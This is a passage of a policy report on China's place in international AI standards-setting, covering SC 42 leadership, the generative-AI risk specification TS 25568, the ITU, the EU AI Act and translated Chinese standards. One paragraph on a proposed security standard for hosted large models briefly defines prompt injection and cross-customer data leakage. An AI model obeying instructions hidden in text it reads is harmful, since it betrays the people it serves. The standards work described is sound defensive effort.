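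China's general policy is to convert international standards into domestic ones, and by the end of 2025 it had converted 88.9% of them, according to SAMR figures in ECNS's *Conversion rate of intl standards hits 88.9%* (2026). In 2023, SAC told the AI committee to convert every SC 42 standard "that should be converted". By July 2025 the committee had adopted two, on terminology and management systems, out of about 40 documents that SC 42 had published. Many of the 40 were recent, and some were technical reports that there is little need to adopt, which partly explains the gap. But GB/T 46347 suggests that the committee also prefers to write its own text when a standard will be used to grade Chinese products.

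### Fast work, with limits abroad

China's system produces guidance documents fastest. SAC/SC 42 registered the projects for grading smart devices in 2025, and the government issued the documents on 8 May 2026, at most sixteen months later. They sort phones, computers, glasses, earphones and other devices into four levels, from L1 for devices that only respond to L4 for those that collaborate with the user. etnet's *【ＡＩ】AI终端智能化分级國標出爐* (2026) adds that a later revision will define L4 more fully.

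Voluntary standards take longer. GB/T 46347 took about 22 to 34 months from project registration to publication, not far below the 36 months ISO and IEC allow. Much of China's apparent speed therefore comes from choosing lighter documents, an option SC 42 also has with its Technical Specifications and Technical Reports.

State coordination helps in ways that a volunteer committee would struggle to match. In 2021, CESI led an association standard for measuring the performance of AI servers. It also took the subject to IEEE, which published a standard in 2022, and promoted a national standard. The project produced a testing tool, AISBench, so companies could apply the standard without building their own test. Huawei, Inspur and Nvidia all took part. Nvidia's participation shows that foreign companies are sometimes involved, though Nvidia was then selling the hardware that the standard measured.

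The coordination is incomplete. In November 2024, MIIT announced its own AI standards committee, MIIT/TC1, with a secretariat at a different ministry institute. It covers large models, testing and AI risk, as SAC/SC 42 already did. The two committees also have parallel projects for embodied intelligence, meaning AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. SAC/SC 42 is building an evaluation system from five standards. MIIT/TC1's project is EAI Bench, a test described in SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*, and six companies have completed its first round. Telecommunications and industry groups also write AI standards, and Jiangsu province has its own committee and draft plan, the Jiangsu Administration for Market Regulation's *江苏省人工智能标准体系建设指南* (2025).

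China has tried to limit the duplication. A national "general group" coordinates AI standards and the organisations responsible for them, and a CESI vice president, Liu Xiangang, is both secretary-general of TC28 and a vice chair of MIIT/TC1. If two texts conflict, a Chinese ministry can settle the matter within China by deciding which one to enforce, but a foreign government that wants to use "the Chinese standard" has no such authority to turn to and may have to choose between several standards.

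Limited foreign access is a bigger obstacle to export. The main drafters of the device-grading documents include the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Honor, Huawei, OPPO, Lenovo, vivo and iFlytek. Having Chinese companies draft the documents was probably the quickest way to get a text that suits the Chinese market. But foreign manufacturers had little chance to point out where the text doesn't fit their products, and the committee has said it may later make the documents mandatory. WAPI's opponents made a similar complaint.

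Some standards also serve a policy of self-reliance. In December 2025 Yang Lei of CESI told SAC/SC 42 that China was moving from dependence on foreign chips, models and test methods to a "closed-loop" system in which domestic suppliers would provide them all. Standards that help different Chinese AI chips work together support this shift. They could also appeal to countries that buy Chinese computing equipment, but are of little use to a buyer with only Nvidia chips.

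The committee's plans for generative AI show how heavily it may tailor international standards. China is leading an international specification on the risks of generative AI, ISO/IEC TS 25568. Alibaba Cloud experts who contribute to it have also proposed a Chinese national standard on the same subject, using the international draft's framework. But one of them told the working group in December 2025 that the draft's technical specifications were unlikely to be directly applicable in China, and that the changes would be too large for the national standard to count even as a modified adoption. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish the national standard before the international specification was finished. Countries that China asks to adopt TS 25568 could reasonably ask why it does not plan to adopt it itself.

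## How Chinese proposals move through ISO, IEC and the ITU

China sends far more experts to SC 42 than most members do, and it now runs two of the committee's five working groups. SESEC reported that in December 2025 China had over 100 registered experts there, spread across all the working groups, six joint groups and two temporary ones. The whole committee had a little over 800 experts from 75 national bodies, an average of about eleven each, so roughly one expert in eight was Chinese.

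These experts allow China to have someone present whenever a group settles a definition or works through comments on a draft, though they bring no extra votes. Small delegations have difficulty doing this across 61 active projects, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists "call fatigue" among the problems that came with the committee's growth.

### Offices in SC 42

The United States holds the two most senior posts in SC 42. ANSI has run the secretariat and Wael William Diab, an American, has chaired the committee since its creation. ISO lists his term as ending at the end of 2027, which would give him about ten years as chair. The chair judges whether a committee draft has reached consensus, so Diab has a say in when any text advances, including Chinese-led ones. ANSI also supplies the committee manager of JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, as JTC 1 confirmed for its May 2026 meeting.

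Leadership of the working groups is more evenly shared. Ireland convenes WG 1, on foundational standards, and WG 3, on trustworthiness. Japan convenes WG 4, on uses of AI. SC 42 appointed these three convenors for 2025 to 2027. China has convened WG 5, on computational approaches, since the group began, first through Tangli Liu and then through Ning Sun, and also provides its secretary.

China seems to have taken over as convenor of WG 2, on data, in the autumn of 2025. Americans had convened the group until then, and the SC 42 business plan of September 2025 still lists David Boyd of the United States. Three months later, SESEC reported that China held the post. The Chinese government's count at the end of 2026, which gives China two of the five convenors, agrees with SESEC.

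China had no convenor in any of the six joint working groups in September 2025. British experts held both convenorships of the group on testing AI, one for SC 42 and one for the software engineering committee. If SC 42 writes test methods that regulators rely on, that group will most likely draft them, and China would have to work there through ordinary experts and votes.

China has done better in newer parts of JTC 1. When the parent committee met in Chengdu in November 2025, SESEC recorded that SC 43, the subcommittee on brain–computer interfaces, had a Chinese chair and that the Chinese convenors of the groups on smart cities and unmanned aircraft were re-elected. China also promoted a new temporary group on neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on the brain), and a Chinese expert became its convenor. A country that asks for a new group and offers someone to lead it will often get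 the post, but it may not get the remit it wants. Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom questioned the scope of SC 43's work at the same meeting, and the subcommittee now has a group working on a clearer definition.

*China deepens standards cooperation* (Cheng, 2025) quotes ISO's secretary-general, Sergio Mujica, as saying that about 99% of ISO's technical committees include Chinese experts and that China provides leadership in around 10% of them.

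### The documents China leads

Chinese experts had led six published SC 42 documents by December 2025 and were leading five more. SESEC gives the titles:

| Document | Subject | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24372 | Overview of computational approaches | Technical Report | Published 2021 |
| TS 4213 | Measuring how well models classify | Technical Specification | Published 2022 |
| 5259-4 | Process for managing data quality | International Standard | Published 2024 |
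| 5392 | Structure of knowledge engineering systems | International Standard | Published 2024 |
| TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Technical Specification | Published 2024 |
| TR 17903 | Computing devices for machine learning | Technical Report | Published 2024 |
| 4213 | Measuring performance on four kinds of task | International Standard | In progress |
| 25623 | Describing machine-learning models | International Standard | In progress |
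| 25872-1 | Adding knowledge to pretrained models | International Standard | In progress |
| TS 42112 | Making model training more efficient | Technical Specification | In progress |
| TS 25568 | Risks of generative AI | Technical Specification | In progress |

Only two of the six published documents are full International Standards, and two are Technical Reports. The new work is more ambitious, as three of the five projects are intended to become standards. One of these, 4213, would turn the 2022 specification into a full standard and extend it from classification to regression, clustering and recommendation.

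China had led about 15% of the 40 documents SC 42 had published by September 2025, a large share for one of 49 full members. It led a smaller share of the active projects, 5 out of 61, or about 8%. This lower share of unfinished work suggests that China is not taking over the committee.

Its projects are also concentrated. Three of the five (4213, 25872-1 and TS 42112) belong to WG 5, and 25623 belongs to WG 2. China therefore convenes the groups responsible for four of its five projects. Even a neutral convenor arranges the meetings and decides how long to spend on a disputed comment. (WG 5's plans for the next five years and beyond also include a "potential AGI related topic", so if SC 42 takes up artificial general intelligence, the first discussions may well take place in a group with a Chinese convenor.)

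Chinese proposals do meet resistance. In October 2024, at a meeting in Versailles, SC 42 decided whether to send several proposals to a ballot of members. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) name the countries that objected:

| Proposal | Nominated leader from | Objections | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing machine-learning models | China | UK, US | 7 |
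| Quality of generative AI output data | India | Australia, Germany, UK, US | 4 |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, UK, US | 3 |
| De-identifying training data | India | US | 1 |
| Template for documenting ethical implications | South Korea | Germany, UK | 2 |
| Framework for human–machine teaming | Japan | None | 1 |

The United States opposed the Chinese-led project, but it also opposed all three Indian-led ones, two of which drew more objections than China's. The resolutions don't include reasons for the votes, but the objections are at least as consistent with a general reluctance to start new work as with a campaign against China. The Chinese-led project also drew seven abstentions, the most for any proposal in the table. These are harder to interpret, and might reflect doubts about China, doubts about the subject, or something else.

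The project passed its ballot despite the objections and became ISO/IEC 25623. WG 2 had recommended it while David Boyd, an American, was convenor, and the American national body then opposed it. The system is supposed to allow such disagreement between a working group and its convenor's national body.

The resolutions also give some indication of who writes the text, because SC 42 recorded a country beside each project editor it reappointed in Versailles. Of the 27 appointments, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had four each, South Korea had three, and China had two, as did the United States, India and Canada. Austria, France, Sweden and Australia had one each.

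This list leaves out editors who did not need reappointment, so it understates China's role, but it is still useful for comparing subjects. Germans were editing the standard on assessing an AI system's impact on people and the one setting requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. The two Chinese editors were editing the documents on controllability and knowledge engineering. The two German-edited standards would probably be more useful to a government drawing up AI rules, though controllability could matter too.

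### A specification for generative AI risks

The Chinese-led project closest to the concerns of the AI safety forums is TS 25568. It formally began on 29 October 2024, when the secretariat circulated ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's proposal form, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), for a vote that closed on 22 January 2025. The form lists SC 42 itself as the proposer and Heather Benko, the committee's American manager, as the contact, although Chinese officials present the project as a Chinese proposal. China's role appears under "project leader", where the nominee is Qing An of Alibaba.

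An international committee therefore adopted the idea before the ballot. This doesn't make the Chinese claim false, because the project leader guides the drafting and Alibaba's experts have contributed to it. But the project had more support than a proposal from China alone would have needed, and it needed that support to advance.

The proposers start from risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. People without specialist training might use it to obtain malicious software or knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model can produce convincing falsehoods, leak personal information or reproduce copyrighted work. Users may come to depend on a system they don't understand, which leaves them open to manipulation. Attackers can mislead a model through its prompts, or through user feedback if the model keeps learning from it. The proposers also mention the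 effect on employment, including new jobs and redundancies.

SC 42 already had a standard on managing AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, and one on management systems, ISO/IEC 42001. The proposers argue that neither goes into enough detail on generative AI, and that no existing ISO standard identifies who is responsible for dealing with its risks. They plan to fill the gap in four steps:

1. Set out objectives for a generative AI system, against which an organisation can look for risks.
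2. Identify where risks come from at each stage of the system's life, from design to retirement.
3. Analyse the consequences of each risk and, where possible, the factors that make it more or less likely.
4. Recommend controls, and identify which of the parties involved should apply them.

The last step is probably the most useful. Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot from a software firm, which built it on another company's model, and the chatbot invents a drug dose. The model developer could have trained the model to make fewer such errors, the software firm could have made the chatbot check doses against a reference work, and the hospital could have required a pharmacist to approve them. The proposers say it is inefficient to make a party responsible at a stage where it has no control over the risk. Alibaba releases models that other companies adapt, so this division of responsibility affects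 its business, and its interest in leading the project is easy to understand. The division would matter just as much to Alibaba's American competitors.

Much of the content will come from work led by others, so a Chinese leader has less freedom than the title suggests. The form compares the proposal with 16 existing or planned documents. The proposed standard would take its terminology and life-cycle model from SC 42, refer to two drafts from the cybersecurity committee on security and privacy, and use another SC 42 project for ethical questions.

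The specification lists the same concerns as the safety institutes, but it follows the tradition of ISO risk management. Its scope does not include a test for dangerous capabilities or a level of risk at which a company should stop development. A developer could follow the guidance faithfully and still have no agreed way to measure whether its model helps somebody make a weapon.

The project belongs to WG 3, which has an Irish convenor. *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, gives 12 February 2025 as the starting date and lists the text as a committee draft. The P-members would still have to vote on it before publication. The last target date on the original form is 20 January 2027, presumably for publication. Chinese officials were still calling the document a proposal in late November 2026, so it had probably not been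 published by then.

According to Xinhua, SAMR called TS 25568 the world's first international standards proposal on the governance of generative AI. The claim to be first depends on the word "governance", because in the same month that TS 25568 went out for its vote, SC 42 agreed to ballot the Indian-led proposal on the quality of generative AI's output data, a related but more technical problem.

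It is less clear how much China itself intends to use the document. In December 2025, one of the document's drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, expected China's national standard to differ from it substantially (see the previous section).

A year later, a CESI expert, Jia Yijun, described the standard differently. Kong (2026), in *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？*, an article for the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, quotes Jia as saying that Chinese model companies can directly cite the guidance in product development, content review, model evaluation and compliance. The two statements can be partly reconciled, because a company could use the international method for listing risks and assigning responsibility, then apply Chinese rules to decide which outputs are unacceptable. Content review is the hardest case, because Chinese law goes well beyond what an international committee is likely to agree on.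 The text may also have changed during the year. Still, the Alibaba expert's earlier statement is the better guide unless the Chinese national standard turns out closer to TS 25568 than he expected. He was explaining a drafting problem to colleagues, whereas Jia was promoting the standard in a state newspaper.

### What the figure of 78 covers

SAMR's total of 78 international AI standards is about seven times the number of SC 42 documents that SESEC attributed to Chinese leadership eleven months earlier. Both figures can be right because SAMR and SESEC counted different things.

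The word "led" accounts for some of the difference. At the press conference on 24 November, Sun Wei, deputy head of SAMR's standards innovation department, said that China had taken the lead (牵头) in 29 general standards (Fu 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*). For the 49 standards on particular industries, he used the looser term 统筹推动, roughly "coordinated and pushed forward", and referred to the work of 15 Chinese technical bodies. In its English headline, Xinhua wrote that China "leads" the development of all 78. China does appear to have led some of the 49 in the ordinary sense, but Sun did not claim that it had the project leader for every one.

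Even in the narrower sense, a country that leads a standard does not write it alone, because the project leader has to deal with comments from other countries and get the text through their votes. TS 25568 presumably counts as Chinese-led, and Xinhua also says China developed it jointly with several countries.

"AI" covers a good deal as well. Officials gave these examples from the four industries they discussed:

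- For smart cities, members have published a standard on data and functions for city information models, which are digital representations of a city. A standard on using AI in a city's operations, with experts from 16 countries, has only won approval as a project.
- For manufacturing, the first part of a series on predictive maintenance is out. It concerns the use of AI to service industrial equipment before it fails.
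- For logistics, China started an ISO technical committee that now has over 30 participating countries, and it runs the secretariat. A guide to smart warehousing has become an approved project.
- For water supply, ISO has published general management guidelines and a standard on data management. Work on using AI in drinking water services is still under way.

The maintenance standard is about AI. The published water standards may have more to do with digital records and sensors, since there is a separate project on AI in drinking water. SAMR may have included the water standards because a water company needs good data before it can use AI. By that reasoning, though, much of the standards work on digital infrastructure could count as AI.

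SAMR did not say how many of the 78 are published. Officials named at least ten published documents: the six from SC 42, the maintenance standard, the two on water and at least one on city models. There may be more, because they were giving examples, not a full list. The 78 cannot all have been finished, since SAMR's examples include projects that members had only recently approved.

The 29 general standards include some of SC 42's work and some from other committees. If all eleven documents in the table above are among them, the other 18 are either newer projects or come from other committees. Several examples in Kong's article concern how people interact with machines, which is mostly the work of JTC 1's subcommittee on user interfaces. Standards on affective computing (systems that detect and respond to human emotions) had reached the final draft stage. In July 2026 China also registered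 preliminary projects on interfaces for robots, on control by eye movement and muscle signals, and on AI agents for people with impaired vision. Preliminary projects are some way from becoming standards, and Kong does not make clear whether the 78 include them.

China has also proposed a standard on the security of services that run large models for customers. It sets out the threats to a service's inputs, the model's processing, its outputs and the underlying infrastructure. These threats include prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, and data leaking from one customer to another. This may become a more practical safety standard than the broad guidance in TS 25568, because an engineer can check for a specific kind of attack.

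Sun told Kong that China had nearly 400 registered experts in ISO and IEC work on AI. For SC 42 he gave a figure of 155 人次, a unit that counts registrations rather than people, so an expert in three working groups counts three times. This is compatible with SESEC's older figure of over 100 individuals. At most 155 of the nearly 400 experts can therefore be working in SC 42, and well over half must be in other committees.

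In February 2026, *China Daily* reported SAMR's claim that China led the formulation and release of 285 international standards across all fields in 2025 alone. By comparison, 78 AI standards, counted at every stage and over an unstated number of years, is not an extraordinary number. It indicates a broad effort, with much of its growth in applied fields where China has the factories and cities for trials and sometimes runs the committee. It is much weaker evidence of influence over the general rules for AI, which is better judged by looking at SC 42.

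At the same press conference, SAMR also said it was having 78 Chinese national standards on AI translated into 12 languages, including English and Khmer. This figure is unrelated to the other 78 it announced. These standards are domestic documents, and translating them does not mean that an international body has approved them.

### How the ITU differs

China has more ways to submit proposals at the ITU than at ISO or the IEC. Governments and member companies submit written "contributions" to study groups in the ITU's standards arm, ITU-T. If a group accepts a subject, it opens a "work item", which may become a Recommendation. A Chinese company that joins the ITU can submit its own text rather than go through a national delegation. In July 2025 Bilel Jamoussi, an ITU official, said that 69 Chinese organisations were contributing to the ITU's standards work (Zheng, 2025, *Intl experts convene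 to align AI standards during WAIC 2025*).

Approval is usually simpler too. For most technical subjects, a study group agrees that a text is ready, and the ITU then gives members four weeks to comment. If nobody raises a substantive problem, the Recommendation is approved without a ballot. Governments have a slower procedure for subjects with regulatory or policy implications. Opponents of a text can object under either procedure, but only if they follow the work closely enough to recognize the problem.

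Exovera found in 2022 that China dominated participation in ITU-T more than any country did in ISO. It attributed this partly to "non-competitive opportunities", in which China takes up posts and proposes work that others are not contesting. This limits the significance of China's lead, since companies elsewhere may have stayed away from a subject because they did not expect to use the resulting standards.

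Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer, was secretary-general of the ITU from 2015 to 2022, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, succeeded him. The secretary-general runs the agency and represents it abroad but does not decide which Recommendations pass, so the change affected technical work less than the attention it received might suggest.

Facial recognition is the best-known example of Chinese activity in the ITU. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, citing leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and surveillance in cities and vehicles. Critics feared that developing countries would copy such standards into their own rules and then buy Chinese equipment that already met them. They also objected to leaving decisions about surveillance to meetings of telecommunications engineers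 that included few specialists in privacy or human rights.

A proposal has no standing until the ITU approves it, so the episode is better evidence of what these companies wanted than of what they obtained. Even after approval, Recommendations are voluntary. The critics would be right about the effect only if a government wrote the text into its rules or purchasing contracts and then bought something it would not otherwise have bought. Their worry about the forum is still reasonable, because a specification for a surveillance camera can determine what information the system records about a face, and a study group could approve it with very little public discussion.

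### American policy since July 2025

The episode was still influencing American policy in July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan criticised Chinese companies for trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance in international bodies, and listed the ITU among the organisations whose AI work concerned the White House. It also criticised what it saw as burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. The White House asked the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in diplomatic and standards bodies to promote innovation and American values, and to counter authoritarian influence.

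This policy of staying in and competing survived a broader American retreat from international organisations. The United States announced in the same month that it would leave UNESCO, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered its withdrawal from 66 other bodies. The ITU was not among them, and American officials named it as a place where they would rather spend money because of the competition with China. Their statement did not itself fund sending engineers to study groups.

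Such an order does not reach ISO or the IEC in any case, because they are not treaty organisations and the American member of ISO is ANSI, a private body. ANSI was still running both JTC 1 and SC 42 in 2026. UNESCO is only a non-voting liaison of SC 42, so leaving UNESCO does not weaken the American position in that committee.

The US government therefore has limited means of carrying out its own policy. It can send officials to meetings and coordinate positions with allies, but most of the American experts in these bodies work for companies, which decide whether taking part is worth the time. In 2022, Exovera recommended that the government offer incentives for more Americans to participate. The Action Plan specified no funding for its instruction on standards bodies, while China's central and local governments pay for participation. The loss of WG 2 is a small example of how the United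 States could keep the chair and the secretariat but have fewer people running the groups where experts write the first drafts.

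## Whether other countries adopt the standards China leads

ISO and IEC can publish a standard, but they can't make anyone use it. Chinese officials have one prominent example of foreign uptake in AI. At SAMR's press conference on 24 November 2026, Fu reported, CESI vice president Fan Kefeng said that "relevant EU bodies" had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, the Chinese-led standard on data quality, as an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance. European standards bodies did adopt the standard, but his claim about compliance is much harder to support, because giving a standard a legal role is a separate decision from adopting it.

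### From publication to use

Suppose SC 42 publishes a standard on how an AI system should record its own errors. Before the standard affects which system a hospital in Lisbon buys, some or all of the following have to happen.

1. A national or regional standards body adopts the text under its own number. ISO members, China included, often don't do this. Adoption can also be the end of the story, if nobody then opens the document.
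2. A law, a regulator or another standard refers to it. This step fails if the text doesn't cover what the law requires, or defines its terms differently.
3. Somebody tests products or audits companies against it. An assessor needs requirements definite enough that a company can fail them, and customers have to trust the assessor.
4. A buyer asks for it, for example in the conditions of a public tender. Buyers may decide against this if too few suppliers comply, or they may ask for it and never check.

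The order can vary. A hospital can require a standard that no law mentions, as long as suppliers have a way to show they meet it.

### How the AI Act gives standards legal force

Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, if a high-risk AI system conforms to a standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can choose another method, but then it has to prove that the method is good enough. If it follows a cited standard, the authorities have to disprove conformity, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

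The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular subjects, and JTC 21 drafts them. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. When a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the Act and decides whether to cite it. The check matters because European standards bodies could, in theory, adopt documents that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong", as Smith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*.

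For the AI Act, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. By early December 2026, only quality management had a cited standard, EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC announced its publication that July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, dates the standard's legal effect from 14 October, about three months after its adoption. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), from the law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that it was the first standard cited under the Act and that the presumption of conformity applies to Article 17, on quality management.

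The benefit is narrow. A company that sells hiring software in Europe can follow EN 18286 and gain the presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but not for its training data, which comes under a different article.

JTC 21 is late with the rest. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that takes part in the committee, expects the remaining standards by early 2027 (*The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written*, 2026). The EU has already postponed its deadlines to allow for the delay. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products on 2 August 2028. If the other standards arrive when WITNESS expects and the Commission again needs about three months, companies would have roughly half a year to apply them before the first deadline,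 which isn't long for a company that has to rebuild its documentation.

### ISO/IEC 5259-4 in Europe

ISO/IEC 5259-4 describes how an organisation should manage the quality of the data it uses to train and evaluate machine-learning systems. The organisation plans what quality it needs, evaluates the data, improves it, and then checks that the process worked. A company training a model to find tumours in scans would apply the standard from acquiring the scans, through their labelling by radiologists, to disposing of them. The standard doesn't prescribe a tool or platform.

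Europe adopted this text quickly. The consultation ran from 31 January to 3 April 2025, and the Lithuanian standards body's page for it, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025), records no comments. CEN approved the standard on 18 May "without any modification", according to the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The standards bodies of 34 countries then had until November to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Seven of these countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, are outside the EU.

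So the first half of Fan's claim holds, except that CEN and CENELEC are EU-recognised associations of national standards bodies, not EU institutions. Their approval also wasn't a special endorsement of Chinese work. The Estonian standards body's catalogue (EVS, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025) shows that Europe also adopted Parts 1 to 3 of the same series, and that Estonia brought all four parts into force on the same day.

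The same catalogue entry lists "None" for the EU directives or regulations that ISO/IEC 5259-4 supports. The entry for EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the AI Act. ISO/IEC 5259-4 therefore seems to have no formal connection to the Act, and following it creates no presumption of compliance.

A standard can also serve as a "reference" in a weaker sense, when another European document cites it. JTC 21's technical report *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) cites a different part of the series, Part 2, which covers ways of measuring data quality. But a technical report has no legal effect under Article 40, and China did not lead Part 2.

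A better opportunity may come with prEN 18284, JTC 21's own draft standard on dataset quality and governance. According to DIN's project description, *Artificial Intelligence*, the standard will include requirements as well as metrics for qualities such as representativeness and completeness. If the final text requires companies to follow part of the Chinese-led ISO/IEC 5259-4, and the Commission then cites prEN 18284, ISO/IEC 5259-4 would indirectly gain some legal weight. Fan's description would then be fair, but in November 2026 it was at best premature.

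Companies and outside assessors are free to use ISO/IEC 5259-4 as a guide when preparing for the AI Act, and some may well do so. That is the most generous reading of Fan's words, but reports of the press conference went further. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that the European Union itself had adopted the standard, and that it would be an important technical basis for assessing conformity with European requirements.

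The last two steps look no more advanced. ISO/IEC 5259-4 gives general approaches and guidance, so a certifier would probably start with Part 3, which has "requirements" in its title. A hospital could ask suppliers to document their training data as Part 4 describes, but Fan did not name any buyer that does.

The Commission also decided that ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's best-known standard, was not enough for the AI Act, because its goals and definitions don't match the quality management system that the Act requires. It asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286. SESEC reported that Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs JTC 21, told an audience in Shanghai in July 2025 that the risk model and regulatory focus of ISO/IEC 42001 differ from Europe's. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that Europe held back the Chinese-led document because of who led it.

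ISO/IEC 5259-4 is also only partly Chinese. SC 42's working group on data drafted it, as DIN's *Artificial intelligence* confirms. Americans convened that group until 2025. Part 4 is the only part of the series on SESEC's list of China-led documents, so experts from other countries must have led Parts 1 to 3, which cover terminology, measures and management requirements. Part 4 presumably draws on all three. ISO doesn't disclose who wrote which passage.

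### Europe as a rival source of rules

China has nothing comparable to Article 40 outside its borders. A Chinese company that wants to sell hiring software in Germany has a strong reason to follow EN 18286, even if it already meets every Chinese national standard. Once CEN and CENELEC approve a standard, all 34 member countries must adopt it. China's cooperation agreements, by contrast, generally let each partner decide which standards to adopt.

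China also has no vote in JTC 21. Experts join through the standards bodies of CEN and CENELEC's member countries, as WITNESS did in March 2026 through the British one. A Chinese company with a European office might join the same way, but it would be only one member of a European delegation. By Hallensleben's count in 2025, the committee had over 1,000 experts from more than 25 countries, which makes it larger than SC 42.

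Europe also competes inside the international bodies. StandICT.eu, an EU-backed programme, has paid over €7 million to more than 900 European experts for work on information technology standards. The payments average roughly €8,000 each, closer to a travel budget than a salary, but the programme addresses the same problem as China's local subsidies.

The European system has weaknesses that limit its appeal as a model. The standards the European Commission requested cover high-risk uses, while general-purpose models come under a voluntary code of practice. WITNESS complains that company representatives overwhelmingly fill the drafting meetings and that civil society is "barely there". WITNESS wants more seats for groups like itself, but it has attended the meetings. On 27 November 2026, three days after Fan's announcement, the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU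 institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how the AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). European officials will find it harder to criticise closed drafting in China while they face this complaint at home.

The European Commission has proposed a reform that would cut the average time for developing a European standard from six years to four. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, it would also allow wider use of outside technical specifications under defined conditions. Depending on those conditions, this could include a specification from a body where Chinese companies are strong. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to agree to the reform.

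For now, China's best way into European standards is probably through international standards that Europe adopts, as happened with ISO/IEC 5259-4. The Commission says Europe prefers to rely on international standards where they fit the law. A technical text on an uncontroversial subject can pass through SC 42 and into 34 national catalogues without anyone in Europe changing a word. JTC 21 is more likely to write its own standard the closer the subject comes to legal duties or fundamental rights.

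Hallensleben returned to Shanghai for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17–20 July 2026, where he gave a keynote speech and JTC 21 held exchanges with CESI and SAC/SC 42. He argued that the next phase of standards work would move beyond risk and compliance towards measurable quality, test methods and particular uses of AI. CEN-CENELEC said the exchanges covered the European and Chinese regulatory frameworks, where the two sides' approaches might complement each other, and possible cooperation on governance and testing. It announced no joint standard and no agreement between the two sides to accept each other's test results. Testing is still a sensible place to start, because engineers can agree on how to measure a model's error rate even if they disagree about what the model should be allowed to say.

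### Translations and agreements outside Europe

Elsewhere, China is mainly promoting its own national standards. SAMR has published translations of a first batch of 15, on subjects such as large models and AI server performance, in languages including English, Khmer and Lao. It is now having 78 national standards translated into 12 languages, including standards on AI agents, smart devices and machine vision. Kong calls translation the first hurdle, because a foreign government has to be able to find and read a standard before it can use it.

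Translated standards could matter a good deal to a small country. ISO publishes mainly in English and French, and a ministry in Vientiane with few AI specialists may prefer a finished text in Lao to writing its own. The server standards are the easiest to reuse, because a government buying a data centre could ask every bidder for results from the same performance test. The ministry would have to adapt the large-model standards, because they partly test compliance with Chinese law.

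China has paired the translations with a set of agreements and working groups, which Sun Wei of SAMR listed for Kong:

| Partner | What China has announced |
|---|---|
| Cambodia and Laos | A joint "Nanning Initiative" with their communications and technology ministries, and a joint project on AI standards with each country |
| ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states | A working group on standards innovation |
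| Russia | A working group on AI standards and conformity assessment, and joint research on testing large models |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | AI standards included in a joint action plan for 2026–2027 |
| BRICS | Participation in a series of meetings on AI standards |

The Russian arrangement goes furthest because it includes conformity assessment, which means checking products against standards. So far the two countries are only researching assessment methods, but if they eventually accepted each other's test results, a Chinese developer could test a model once and sell it in both markets. The projects with Laos and Cambodia could lead to national standards based on Chinese texts, but Sun did not say that either country had adopted one.

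Better evidence would be a foreign law that cites a Chinese AI standard, a tender that requires one, or a certificate that a foreign buyer accepts. The headline of Kong's article is a question about whether people abroad are using the AI standards China leads, but the article contains no example of any of these. It was based on interviews with the officials responsible and ran in a state newspaper, which would have been the natural place to announce one. Some cases may have attracted no publicity, because governments don't publish every contract, and a Chinese firm building a data centre abroad may work to the Chinese standards its engineers know without the customer asking for them. Still, if a foreign regulator had written a Chinese AI standard into its rules, SAMR would have had every reason to mention it.

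Sun told Kong that Chinese companies still face considerable difficulty with certification and trade abroad, because each country has its own laws and technical standards.

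## Standards set by products: open models and agent protocols

A company can also spread its technical choices abroad without a certificate or a committee vote, by releasing something that other people build on. If enough people do, its format becomes a de facto standard, meaning one that is common because products use it.

Suppose ten AI assistants each need to work with a hundred outside tools, such as calendars and databases. If every pair needs its own connector, programmers have to write

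$$10 \times 100 = 1{,}000$$

of them. If everyone follows one protocol, each assistant and each tool has to support it only once, which makes

$$10 + 100 = 110.$$

Each tool that supports an agent protocol makes the protocol more useful to AI assistants, which gives other toolmakers a reason to support it. A better-designed rival can fail because no tools support it at first.

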